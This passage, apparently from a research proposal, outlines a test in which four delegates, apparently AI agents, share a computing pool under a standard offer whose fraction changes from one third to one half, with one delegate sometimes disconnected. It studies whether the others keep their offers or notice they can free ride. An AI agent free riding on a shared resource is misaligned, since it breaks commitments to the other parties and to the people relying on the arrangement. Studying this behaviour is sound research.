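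The computing pool in the previous section would make a good direct test. Researchers could give four delegates the standard offer, changing only its fraction from one third to one half, and disconnect one delegate in some of the runs. They would then see whether the other three keep to their offers, and how many delegates notice that they can free ride when the fraction is one half.
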